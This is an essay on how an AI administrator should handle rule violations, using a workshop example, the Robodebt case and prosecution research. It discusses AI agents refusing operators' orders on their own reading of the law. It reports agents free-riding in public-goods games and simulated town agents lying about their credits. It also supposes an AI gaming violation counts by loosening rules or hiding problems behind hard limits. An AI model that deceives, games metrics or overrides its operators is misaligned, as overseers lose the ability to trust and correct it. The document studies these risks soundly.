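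The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that manage workers or decide who gets public benefits. Human overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

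The Act's bans on certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties described here were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An operator could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to overturn decisions, show that person the same averaged wage figures that caused the software's errors, and still penalise thousands of innocent people.

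### Should an AI refuse unlawful orders?

Review and appeals also depend on officials who are willing to act on what they learn. Robodebt continued for years after its managers had reason to know it was unlawful. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes a safeguard that doesn't rely on such officials. The law would require AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to be designed to refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for order it.

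Human employees sometimes hesitate to carry out an unlawful order. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI agents without this design, which they call "AI henchmen", would hesitate much less. Michigan illustrates the concern, since the contractor there saw the staff's hesitation as a fault to correct. The safeguard should be compulsory, because an operator that wants fewer refusals will choose an AI that doesn't refuse. Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines usually required programmers to translate each law into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability.

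An alternative is to hold developers, operators or users liable for what their AI does, which would give them a reason to keep it within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues also support liability, but they consider it weak in government, where the state and its officials, such as the two Michigan supervisors, often have immunity.

The objection that an AI may be wrong about the law is harder to answer. In Robodebt, 114 tribunal decisions accepted income averaging, although the Royal Commission found that they hadn't considered the relevant legislation. An AI that refused to average incomes in 2015 would have been right, but it would have been acting on its own reading of the law against that of ministers. Another AI might misread a benefits law and withhold lawful payments from 400,000 people overnight, repeating one mistake across everyone as happened in Robodebt.

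The danger is smaller if imposing sanctions is the only thing the AI may refuse to do. Issuing a lawful debt three months late costs the government some interest, which is less serious than an unlawful debt that leaves a person unable to pay their rent. An AI that thought averaging was illegal could decline to issue the debts, explain why, and leave a court to settle the question. It would have to send its reasons to someone outside the department, such as an ombudsman, because Robodebt's managers carried on after receiving legal advice against averaging.

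## When is it right to let violations pass?

Refusing to issue an unlawful debt is fairly easy to justify, because nobody had the right to demand the money. It is harder to decide whether an administrator should ever let people break a lawful rule. Thomas (2024), in an essay on criminal law, argues that it sometimes should. Thomas thinks that even a state with plenty of resources and no obviously unjust laws has some duty not to enforce its own law, although other considerations can outweigh that duty.

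### Reasons for tolerance

The simplest reason to let a violation pass is that it does almost no harm. If a member overruns in the last slot of the day, nobody is waiting for the machine, and a fine would take more of the owner's time than the overrun took from anyone. But an administrator has to add up small harms before it dismisses them. Sixty overruns a week of five minutes each, all before busy slots, take five hours from waiting members.

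A rule may also be outdated, or may cover far more than its purpose requires. Around 1930, the political scientist Schuyler Wallace asked American district attorneys whether they ever ignored archaic or unpopular laws. Almost all of the roughly 300 who replied said there were many laws they never enforced, according to *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025), a law review article. They commonly ignored bans on adultery and Sunday trading, and parts of the traffic code. The workshop's rule has a similar problem on a small scale, because it exists to protect the next member but applies even when there isn't one.

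Letting violations pass can show that a rule is stricter than it needs to be. If members stay half an hour late every evening for a month and nothing goes wrong, the owner learns that the workshop could close later. The owner wouldn't learn this if the administrator prevented every overrun. Tolerance also leaves some room for dissent, including from people who think a rule is wrong but wouldn't risk a suspension to say so.

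A member who breaks a rule by staying to put out a fire is a justified exception, so none of these reasons is needed to let the violation pass. *PAVE* tests for such exceptions by checking whether breaking the rule is necessary, proportionate and the only option.

### Policy, neglect and favouritism

An outsider can't easily tell whether an administrator that issues no fines has decided not to, hasn't noticed the violations, or is protecting its friends. *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, by Dewey, Woll and Ronconi, warns against assuming that incomplete enforcement must come from weak institutions or corruption. Letting violations pass should be a deliberate decision, made for reasons that apply to everyone in the same position. When Luna, the AI shop manager, failed to act on staff lateness, that was a policy only if Luna had chosen it.

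American prosecutors illustrate the difference between announced and covert leniency. Over the past decade, reformist prosecutors have announced that they generally won't prosecute certain offences, such as marijuana possession. Their critics say prosecutors should judge each case on its own facts. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* argues that conventional prosecutors have always ignored whole categories of crime too, but informally and out of sight. These have included, at various times and places, lynching, domestic violence and crimes by the police. The article favours the reformers, but its historical point doesn't depend on that. Covert leniency tends to benefit people who already have influence, and voters can't object to a policy they don't know about.

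An AI administrator is even less able to claim that it has no policy. If it excuses every overrun under five minutes, that is a rule even if nobody wrote it down, and the owner can find it by sorting the log.

A reasonable argument for keeping leniency quiet is that people take advantage of leniency they can count on. If the workshop AI announced a ten-minute grace period, some members who now leave on time would plan to use all of it. Fewer would do so if the AI forgave short overruns without saying so. But with 400 members talking to each other, the secret wouldn't last, and until everyone knew, only those with well-informed friends would benefit.

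Announcing a policy of leniency also gives opponents something to attack. Texas and Georgia have passed laws against refusing to enforce whole categories of offence, and voters have removed several reformist prosecutors. Police in many places continued to make arrests they knew would not lead to prosecution. An operator that wants its AI to be lenient should expect some of its own staff to work against the policy.

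### Dropping minor charges in Suffolk County

The best evidence on the effects of leniency comes from Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) examines 67,060 cases there from 2004 to 2018 involving minor nonviolent offences, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct and driving without a valid licence. Prosecutors dropped 20% of them at the first hearing.

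Simply comparing defendants whose cases were dropped with those who were prosecuted would be misleading, because prosecutors tend to drop the cases of people who seem less likely to reoffend. Agan and colleagues instead used the way prosecutors were assigned. Supervisors assigned them to courtrooms about a week at a time, and each handled whatever cases came up that day, so whether a defendant got a strict or lenient prosecutor was close to random. The researchers measured each prosecutor's leniency from their other cases. Defendants whose prosecutor was 10 percentage points more lenient were about 5.4 points more likely to have their case dropped. Comparing that gap with the gap in later offending gives the effect of dropping a case, but only for defendants whose outcome depended on which prosecutor they got.

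For those defendants, dropping the case reduced the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years from about 55% to 26%. Among people with no criminal record, the chance fell by 81%. Among people with a record, the effect was unclear and might have been an increase.

Agan and colleagues think the record itself explains this. In Massachusetts, a prosecution creates a record that some employers can see, even if the court never convicts, and 73% of the prosecuted cases ended without a conviction. Somebody with a clean record has more to lose from a second offence. The police may instead have been quicker to charge people who already had records. But among first-time defendants, the fall was clear for offences that leave officers little choice about making an arrest, which suggests that the defendants' behaviour changed.

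The result covers only about 10% of defendants. The data don't identify the prosecutor in 67% of otherwise suitable cases, although several checks suggest these gaps didn't distort the result. The study also can't rule out that people whose cases were dropped moved away or offended elsewhere.

The study also covers people who had already been caught. Those the prosecutor let go had still faced a criminal complaint and a court date, so the study compares prosecution with something like a stern warning and doesn't support ignoring people altogether. Future employers won't see a $20 workshop fine, so waiving it would probably not produce the same benefit. The finding applies better to sanctions that stay on someone's record, such as a permanent strike on a worker's account.

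A lenient policy might also encourage offences by people who have never been caught. Rachael Rollins became district attorney of Suffolk County in January 2019 after promising not to prosecute most nonviolent misdemeanours, and her office published the policy two months later. The share of such cases that prosecutors dropped rose by about 6 percentage points. The share of defendants who faced a new complaint within a year fell by about 3 percentage points, and reported crime showed no sign of increasing up to February 2020.

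This is encouraging, but the fall is suspiciously large. The extra dropped cases could account for all of it only if more than half of the people affected would otherwise have faced a new complaint within a year, compared with 30% of prosecuted defendants in general, so something else probably contributed. Fourteen months is also a short time for people to learn that the odds have changed.

### Amnesties

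An amnesty forgives past violations but keeps the rule in force. Suppose the workshop has 300 overruns waiting for review and the owner can review 30 a week. A member who overran today would hear nothing for ten weeks. Cancelling the backlog would let the owner deal with new overruns in the week they happen.

An amnesty alone, however, leaves the expected fine at $5, so members still gain by staying late. The AI would also have to make fines more likely, for example by concentrating enforcement on one group of members at a time.

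Repeating the amnesty would be dangerous. If every overrun led to a $20 fine, but members thought there was more than a 60% chance that another amnesty would cancel it, the expected fine would fall below $8 and members would again gain by staying late. Those who had already paid would also have a grievance, and refunding 200 such fines would cost the owner $4,000. The owner can't work out from these figures how many members would treat an amnesty as a fresh start and how many would wait for the next one.

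### Who pays for leniency?

Lawyers have studied under-enforcement as a problem in its own right since at least Natapoff's *Underenforcement* (2006). Its most serious harm is to victims. Tuerkheimer's *Underenforcement as Unequal Protection* (2016) argues that critics of the police have focused on excessive enforcement and overlooked the people the state denies protection. Her example is rape, where officers' biases often influence the decision not to investigate.

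When the workshop AI excuses a member who caused a delay, it is being generous with somebody else's time. Laufer and Hughes (2016) use the term "justice remainders" for crimes to which the state doesn't respond, whether or not it has a good reason, and they stress the importance of recognising the victims. The member who arrives at ten o'clock and can't start until a quarter past is a victim on a much smaller scale. The AI could excuse the person who caused the delay and still easily recognise the delayed member, by telling them that it has recorded what happened and offering them 15 minutes on another day.

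Members who follow the rule also lose, because anyone who leaves on time gives up about $8 and can see others keep it. In the coins experiment, many people said they would be less willing to follow the rule if few others did, so leniency towards 120 members could lead some of the other 280 to stop complying.

Selective leniency creates distrust, even when there may be an innocent explanation. In Suffolk County, 85% of the defendants whose cases prosecutors dropped were citizens and an estimated 31% were white, compared with 74% and 24% of those they prosecuted. These figures don't prove favouritism, because 63% of the dropped cases involved driving offences, compared with 33% of the others. But a defendant who sees only the outcomes can't tell whether prosecutors favoured some groups. An AI administrator should publish how many violations it excuses, for what reasons and for which groups,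 and the operator should check whether similar cases got similar treatment.

### When people can choose a group without sanctions

In a 2006 experiment, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people choose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group whose members could not. In both, members could pay into a common fund that benefited everyone equally. Most people avoided the group with sanctions at first, but they moved there over time, until it contained 93% of participants in the final rounds, and cooperation there was strong. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result from a repeat of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories.

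The incentives are easiest to see in a version for AI agents, from Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven players each get 20 tokens a round. The game multiplies whatever they contribute by 1.6 and shares it equally, so a player's payoff before any sanctions is

(20 − own contribution) + 1.6 × total contributions / number in the group

Each player ends up with 32 tokens if all seven contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token they put in, so anyone who contributes nothing gains about 15.4 tokens at the others' expense. In the group with sanctions, a player can spend one token to take three from another player. If the other six each spend one, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, which is more than they gained by not contributing.

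This is good evidence that people can come to prefer living with sanctions after trying the alternative, but weaker evidence for strict enforcement by an AI. That is because the players sanctioned each other, with no authority above them, and could give rewards as well as punishments. Players also don't always punish the right people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that punishing people who cooperate is widespread.

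AI agents responded to the same choice in very different ways. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested nine models or settings in early 2025, usually in five runs of 15 rounds each.

| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 |
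| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14.9 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 70% | 12.6 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 48% | 9.2 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 43% | 9.3 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 |

The last five rows show models trained to reason before answering. Three of them chose the group without sanctions more than half the time, and o1-mini's stated reason was that contributing nothing there would maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini on its medium setting always chose the group with sanctions, so not all reasoning models avoid enforcement. All five contributed less than the other models. Even the cooperative models used rewards far more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. An operator therefore shouldn't use AI agents to predict whether its human members would accept a lenient regime.

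### Emergence World's first season

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten AI agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, the fifth mixed all four models, and everything else was the same at the start. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who later rebuilt the simulation to test punishments, point out that reporting a crime had no effect and no crime was punished.

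| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes per 100 actions, own town | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The Claude agents set up a working government, with 58 proposals and 332 votes, and committed no crimes. All the Grok agents died within four days. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

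The results don't fit the idea that lawlessness killed the towns that died out. The Gemini agents committed crimes throughout and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed very few and all died. Agents died when they ran out of energy or when others voted to remove them, so a town could fail because nobody organised its supplies. The season also had no town with enforcement to compare them with.

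The stronger finding is that the need for enforcement depends on who is being governed. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The Grok agents committed crimes there at less than a tenth of their rate in the all-Grok town, perhaps because most of their neighbours were peaceful. Akkil and colleagues used the developers' cheaper models and report one run per town, though they say repeated runs turned out similarly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large differences between runs with identical rules, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

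Even the Claude town was less law-abiding than it looked. Agents there told others they had no credits left and were about to shut down, but the town's accounts showed they still had some. The researchers confirmed 18 such lies, more than in any other town. An administrator that counted only violent crime, theft and arson would have seen nothing to enforce.

Enforcing honesty would have been risky, though. The researchers used an AI model to flag possible deception. In the Grok, Gemini and mixed towns, they could confirm only 21 of its 52 flags. Another 14 were wrong, and some of those were against agents that had truthfully reported a theft or an arson. When an administrator can't reliably tell a violation from an innocent act, letting some violations pass may do less damage than punishing the people who report them.

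### What the workshop could tolerate

Tolerance is easiest to defend when the total harm is small, nobody bears it unwillingly, and enforcement would be a greater burden than the harm it prevents. The workshop's overruns don't all meet these conditions. Suppose 50 of the 120 each week happen when the machine has no later booking that day, and the other 70 delay somebody. If each review takes ten minutes, the owner would need more than eight hours a week to review the 50 harmless overruns, and the fines would protect nobody.

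Letting those 50 pass would also help deter the 70 harmful overruns. The 30 reviews would cover only those 70, raising the chance of a fine from 25% to 43% and the expected fine from $5 to about $8.57. That is just above the $8 gain from staying late, so some members would start to leave on time, which would raise the risk for the rest. This small margin would disappear if members valued the extra time slightly more or underestimated the chance of a fine. Still, tolerating harmless overruns has little downside even if it doesn't reduce the harmful ones.

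The AI can waive individual fines, but waiving a whole class of them in advance comes close to rewriting the rule, so it should ask the owner first. It should then tell all 400 members that for the next three months, nobody will be fined for staying on a machine that has no later booking that day, as long as they leave by closing time. The notice should add that fines still apply when someone is waiting. Otherwise, members who see a person working late might think the rule is gone.

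The policy should not cover safety rules, because a member who uses a saw without its guard could lose a hand before the AI has time to reconsider. The AI should also keep logging the overruns it excuses, and agree with the owner in advance on what would end the trial. If overruns that delay somebody rise above 75 a week, the expected fine for them falls below $8 again, and excusing the harmless ones is no longer enough.

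## When should the administrator fix the cause instead?

Even if the workshop AI tolerates the harmless overruns, it still has to deal with those that delay other members. If many of these have the same cause, such as a slow machine or a confusing notice, fixing it may leave far fewer people to fine or excuse. This makes the most sense when the fix is less of a burden than continuing to enforce the rule against everyone the cause affects.

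The administrator can remove a cause by helping people comply, by making a violation less tempting or impossible, or by getting the rule changed.

### Helping people comply

New York City police issue summonses for minor offences such as disorderly conduct, and the people who receive them must appear in court two or three months later. About 40% used to miss their court date, even though the court then issued a warrant for their arrest. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) tested whether many of them had forgotten the date or never noticed it.

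The old form gave the court date near the bottom and mentioned the warrant only on the back. Working with the city, the researchers moved the date and place to the top and put the warrant warning in bold on the front. Officers generally switched forms when they finished a pad, so the researchers could compare people who got an officer's last old forms with people who got the same officer's first new ones. The new form reduced the share of people who missed their court date by 6.2 percentage points, from 47% to about 41%.

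The researchers then ran a randomised trial with the 23,243 people who had given police a phone number. Some received no text messages, and the rest received three in the week before court, each giving the date and place.

| What the messages added | Missed court |
|---|---|
| No messages | 37.9% |
| Prompts to plan for the day | 31.9% |
| A warning about the warrant | 29.0% |
| Both | 28.0% |

On average, the messages reduced missed court dates by 21%. Those that mentioned the warrant worked best, which suggests that some people hadn't known about it. But more than a quarter of people missed court whichever messages they received, so forgetting can't be the only cause. Only 11% of defendants had given a phone number, and they were already slightly more reliable than the rest.

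Other trials support the main finding. *Court date reminders reduce court nonappearance*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 79,255 people, found that reminders significantly reduce missed court dates. But many American reminder programmes cover only certain criminal cases, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2025), a research organisation.

Fishbane and colleagues think reminders are rare partly because the public assumes people skip court on purpose. In one of their experiments, 63% of participants preferred reminders or a clearer form to heavier penalties. This rose to 82% among participants who first wrote down one reason why somebody might miss court by accident. Asking participants for a reason why somebody might skip court on purpose made almost no difference, presumably because they already had one in mind. A workshop owner may similarly assume that overruns are deliberate, so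 the AI should present any evidence of innocent causes before it asks the owner to choose a response.

### Changing the situation

The largest body of evidence on changing the situations in which people break rules comes from problem-oriented policing, which Herman Goldstein proposed in 1979. Officers look for the conditions behind a series of similar incidents instead of responding to each one separately. They then design a response and check whether it worked. The response can include arrests, but it is often more practical. In the London borough of Enfield, a project put gates on residential alleys. Burglaries fell by 59% in the houses it covered and by 10% in nearby houses without gates.

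*Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) combined 34 studies, nine of them randomised. It reports a 33.8% reduction in crime and disorder, but that figure is how much higher crime was without the programme than with it, after allowing for each area's starting level. The reduction is therefore 1 − 1/1.338, or about 25%. The same correction gives only about 8.5% for the randomised studies. The effect on violent crime could have been chance. Some of the largest effects came from projects that police had entered for awards, and these are usually successful projects.

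*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Different Policing Strategies at Hot Spots*, by Taylor, Koper and Woods, directly compared fixing the causes of violence with stricter enforcement in Jacksonville, Florida. The researchers divided 83 small areas with a lot of street violence into three groups. For 90 days, 22 areas had teams working on the causes of violence, 21 had extra patrols, and 40 had ordinary policing. In the areas with extra patrols, violence fell by up to 20% during that period, though the drop could have been chance, and then rebounded. In the areas with problem-solving teams, reported street violence was 33% lower over the 90 days after the teams' work, relative to the areas with ordinary policing.

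This is some evidence that repair lasts longer than a crackdown, although the problem-solving teams also did some enforcement. But CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, rates the Jacksonville programme "No Effects". A later trial that Taylor worked on, at two other sites, found no overall effect on crime, though it took place during the pandemic. Blueprints' *Offender-Focused Policing* reports that in another randomised trial, in Philadelphia, concentrating on particular offenders reduced violence. That trial tested problem-solving poorly, because officers had to do it in their spare time and nearly half the sites turned to nonviolent problems that the study didn't measure.

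Overruns should be easier to repair than street violence because the workshop AI has a record of every session and controls the bookings. Hinkle and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that problem-solving works better on property crime and disorder, and overruns are more like those than like assault.

### Do violations move elsewhere?

A repair may only move violations to another place or time, or change their form, which criminologists call displacement. Hinkle and colleagues found no significant displacement overall, and neighbouring areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer, but many of the studies didn't check for it. In Enfield, there was some concern that the gates had moved burglaries to other parts of the borough. In Jacksonville, calls to the police about violence increased just outside the problem-solving areas, but officially reported incidents did not. Residents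 there may have become more willing to call.

Repair can also change the records without changing behaviour. One police department made a Walmart store deal with minor shoplifting itself, and recorded thefts of goods worth less than $500 fell by 45%. But the store had also begun using a new reporting system, so its staff may simply have reported fewer thefts.

In the workshop, the booking system could refuse jobs that usually take longer than a slot. Some members would then describe a long job as a short one. To find out whether this was happening, the AI would have to compare the jobs people book with how long those jobs take, and check whether overruns have risen on other machines.

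### Changing a rule that causes violations

Sometimes one rule leads people to break another. Chinese food-delivery apps used to count riders' time at red lights towards their delivery deadlines, and they penalised late deliveries. Many riders ran the lights, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026).

Shanghai responded to couriers' traffic violations with stricter enforcement. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai initiates courier safety code to rein in traffic violations* (2025) describes a colour-coded record for each courier. New couriers need a green code, and couriers with a red code may be suspended or blacklisted.

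In July 2026, delivery platforms in Suzhou began testing a change to riders' deadlines. Meituan, one of the platforms, uses live traffic-light data and the rider's location to estimate the time spent waiting at lights, then adds it to the deadline. It expects the system to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year. One rider said riders would no longer have to run red lights, but neither the platforms nor the press reports give figures for violations before and after the change.

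Other changes have also given riders less reason to hurry. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) that some 30-minute deadlines were extended to about 50 minutes during a spell of heavy rain. In Tianjin, a digital entry system now lets riders take their scooters into some residential compounds where going in and out on foot took at least 20 minutes, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Platforms still enforce the rules, though. China Daily describes one that reduced the maximum number of orders per trip from 12 to six or seven, and that warns riders who repeatedly break traffic rules or briefly restricts their accounts.

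### Longer slots or more fines?

Suppose the workshop AI finds that 90 of the 120 weekly overruns happen on two large machines. Slots on these machines are 60 minutes long, but a typical job takes 70, including cleaning up. A member who stops on time spoils about $25 of timber.

Fining everyone who overruns would do little good. The owner would have to review 120 cases a week, which takes 20 hours at ten minutes each. The 90 members would still stay late and pay $1,800 a week between them, because a $20 fine costs less than the timber they would spoil by leaving on time. They would leave on time if they were sure to be fined $30. Some would then choose smaller jobs, and the rest would spoil up to $2,250 worth of timber a week.

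Longer slots have a drawback too, because they leave room for fewer sessions. The two machines run for 12 hours a day, every day, and host 150 sessions a week. Each could fit ten 72-minute slots a day, or 140 a week for both. Ten members would lose their weekly session unless the owner opened for one more slot on five evenings a week.

If the longer slots prevented 80 of the 90 overruns, 40 would remain in the whole workshop. The owner's 30 reviews would then cover three-quarters of them, raising the expected fine from $5 to $15. That is enough to deter members who stay late only for the usual $8 gain.

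The AI could be wrong about the cause, so it should first lengthen the slots on only one machine, chosen at random. Suppose the two machines each have about 45 overruns a week. If overruns fall to about five on the machine with longer slots and stay near 45 on the other, the slots were probably too short. If members then start bringing 80-minute jobs, overruns will return, and lengthening the slots again might only encourage 90-minute jobs.

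### Objections to repair

Fixing the cause can take a long time, and people harmed by violations need protection in the meantime. Nine months into a Jersey City project against drug markets, officers had carried out the full plan at only nine sites, partly because some of them resisted it. A Seattle project was supposed to avoid enforcement altogether, but officers in one area felt they needed it to stabilise the situation.

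The administrator can reduce the harm while it works on the cause. The workshop AI could leave a gap after each long job and still fine anyone who stays an hour late, since a slot that is ten minutes too short doesn't explain an hour's delay.

Fixing the cause may also reward the people who broke the rule. If overruns on the saw lead to longer slots, lathe users might start overrunning to get longer slots too. The AI can weaken this incentive by basing slot lengths on how long jobs take, and by also giving the longer slots to members who left on time. The red-light system weakens it further, because only riders who stop at the light get extra time.

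Repairs that make violations impossible face a harder objection. Goldstein told a story about bus drivers in a small British city who drove past waiting passengers with a smile and a wave. A company representative explained that drivers couldn't keep to the timetable if they stopped for people. If the drivers had stopped, they would have run late and shown that the timetable was unrealistic. They kept to it instead, which hid the problem from anyone who looked only at punctuality.

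The same could happen if the workshop's machines cut out at the end of every slot. The log would show no overruns, and the AI could report success while members threw away half-cut planks. The AI could still get some warning that slots were too short by recording attempts to continue, much as the simulated town's software counted the crimes it blocked. But members would stop trying once they knew it was pointless, so a fall in attempts wouldn't mean that the slots were long enough. Hard limits are best for rules whose purpose is not in doubt, such as the rule against using a saw without its guard.

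### Who may change the rules?

Longer slots fall between the booking changes that the workshop AI can make itself and the rule changes that only the owner can make. They require only a simple change in the booking system, but ten members would lose their weekly session. A sensible rule is that the AI should propose any change that affects what members are entitled to or owe, and let the owner decide.

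The main argument for giving the AI more authority is speed. A delivery platform can't wait for a committee to meet before it extends deadlines in a rainstorm. But if the operator judges the AI by the number of violations, the AI could improve its results just by loosening the rule. Frequent changes would also make it hard for people to know what the rule is.

The owner could give the AI limited authority in advance. For example, the AI could set slot lengths between 60 and 75 minutes with a week's notice, as long as nobody loses a session and the owner can reverse the change. It would need the owner's approval for anything else.

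Members should also have a say, because they know which jobs take longer and bad rules harm them. Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* (2025) reports that drivers and company representatives at the Chinese delivery platform Ele.me signed an agreement on the platform's algorithm and labour rules, including a plan to phase out late-delivery penalties.

### AI agents that write rules

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a simulation called GovSim-SelfGovern, in which AI agents make their own rules. Five agents share a lake, and each needs seven units of fish per round. The fish they leave behind double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Agents write laws, such as catch limits, as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal, the agents vote, and approved laws take effect automatically.

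Rehm ran each of eight models five times in every condition. A run succeeded if the fishery lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved, though agents could still expel each other.

| Fish supply | Who made laws | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | Nobody | 52.5% |
| Plenty | Majority vote | 75.0% |
| Too little for five | Nobody | 0% |
| Too little for five | Majority vote | 2.5% |
| Too little for five | One agent alone | 15.0% |
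| Too little for five | Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Too little for five | Majority vote, with a stocked treasury | 27.5% |

Lawmaking seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the effect is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When fish were too scarce, majority rule achieved almost nothing. Giving one agent sole power raised the success rate to 15%, but this could also be chance. The treasury helped by adding resources that agents could share out. Ten of the 11 successful runs with a treasury kept all five agents, whereas the agents with extended reasoning succeeded only by reducing the group's size.

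The agents' votes also depended on how the software presented a law. Rehm replayed a vote on a law that would expel one member. Agents approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the member, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap. People may react differently, but an AI that proposes longer slots should still tell the owner which ten members would lose their session.

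*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a rule-maker separate from those it governed, as an AI administrator would be. One AI agent played a profit-maximising company, and three played its workers. An AI legislature reviewed the workers' lawsuits and wrote new labour laws where the existing ones left workers unprotected. Over four simulated months, workers averaged 67.5 on a welfare score covering pay, hours and safety, compared with 58.8 in a version without any law. The difference could easily be chance, because each version was run only six times, all on one model, and the scores without law had a standard deviation of 11.8. The experiment also didn't compare revising laws with enforcing fixed ones.

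Whenever the legislature closed a loophole, the company found another way to exploit the workers that no law covered. Because of this displacement in form, a rule-maker may have to repair the same problem several times. The legislature also depended on lawsuits to learn what was wrong. When workers had to pay a fee to sue and were marked absent from work for doing so, their average welfare was 69.6, compared with 74.7 when suing was free. The workshop AI would likewise learn about short slots sooner if members could report them in a few seconds, without admitting to an overrun.

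## How severe should each response be, and in what order?

Even with longer slots, the workshop would still have about 40 overruns a week. The AI has to decide what to do about the members responsible, and whether to treat someone who overruns for the first time the same as someone who does it every week.

### Two kinds of proportionality

Proportionality requires that a response be no more severe than the violation and the purpose of the response justify. In criminal sentencing, this usually means that the penalty should match how much harm the person did and how much they were to blame. European constitutional and human rights law uses a three-part test. A measure must be suitable (it helps achieve a legitimate aim), necessary (no gentler measure would work as well), and balanced (its benefit justifies the burden on the person affected).

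A $900 fine for a ten-minute overrun fails both standards, but the standards can disagree when violations spread. Suppose the AI had never lengthened the slots and there were still 120 overruns a week, so that only a fine above $32 would deter members. A member who paid $20 for a ten-minute overrun two months ago would now pay $33 for another. The extra $13 is for what other members are doing. It might deter people, and the legal test could allow it if nothing gentler worked. But the member has done nothing worse than before, so the heavier penalty is undeserved.

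Announcing the higher fine in advance helps, because anyone can then avoid it by leaving on time. But this doesn't justify the amount, since people could avoid a $900 fine in the same way. A better defence of the higher fine is that an overrun does more harm when the day's bookings are already running late. On the other hand, a member who copies everyone else is arguably less to blame than the first person to stay late. The AI can avoid guessing which matters more by considering how long the member actually delayed somebody.

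The $33 fine would probably also fail the legal test, because it isn't necessary. A $20 fine would be enough if the AI enforced the rule on one group of members at a time. A sensible approach is to use the gentlest measure that works, provided it is no harsher than the violation deserves. If no such measure exists, the AI should ask the owner for more review time or a different rule.

### The enforcement pyramid

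The best-known answer to the question of order is the "enforcement pyramid" from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes how a regulator starts at the bottom of the pyramid by trying to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the suspension or loss of the firm's licence. The base is wide because most cases should end there.

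Ayres and Braithwaite took the method from game theory, where a "tit for tat" player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Gezelius (2019) notes in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* that this makes the regulator forgiving as well as retaliatory. Inspectors return to a softer approach once a reluctant firm starts to comply. The penalties at the top of the pyramid also make the advice at the bottom more effective, because a firm that could lose its licence has a reason to take advice seriously.

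Australia's tax office adopted the idea when evasion of tax on cash income was already widespread. In the late 1990s, many Australians thought this evasion was acceptable and doubted that the office could detect it. According to van der Heijden's *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), under its new model the office assumed that most taxpayers would comply if officials explained why tax mattered, and it reserved prosecution for the few who had stopped caring what the office thought.

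### Graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a similar idea by studying commons, which are resources a community shares, such as pastures and fisheries. She noticed that long-lasting commons often had graduated sanctions, which start mild and get heavier for repeated or more serious offenses. In 1990 she included them among eight design principles for managing a commons, though she regarded the list as speculative.

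In 1621, the Dutch commons of Exel fined anyone who kept too many sheep 6 stuivers for each extra animal, and double for a second offence. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) quote this rule in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, along with one from 1806 about taking manure from another commons. The 1806 fine was 2 gulden for a first offence, 6 for a second, and 12 for a third and any after that. A cap like this prevents repeated small offences from leading to a ruinous fine.

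But when De Moor and colleagues examined the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, some covering several centuries, they found few graduated sanctions. The Dutch commons used them occasionally, and the others hardly ever or never. In the Netherlands and Spain, fewer than half of the rules carried any sanction, compared with 79% in England, where commoners had less control over the rules. De Moor and colleagues suggest that people who helped write the rules understood the reasons for them and needed fewer threats.

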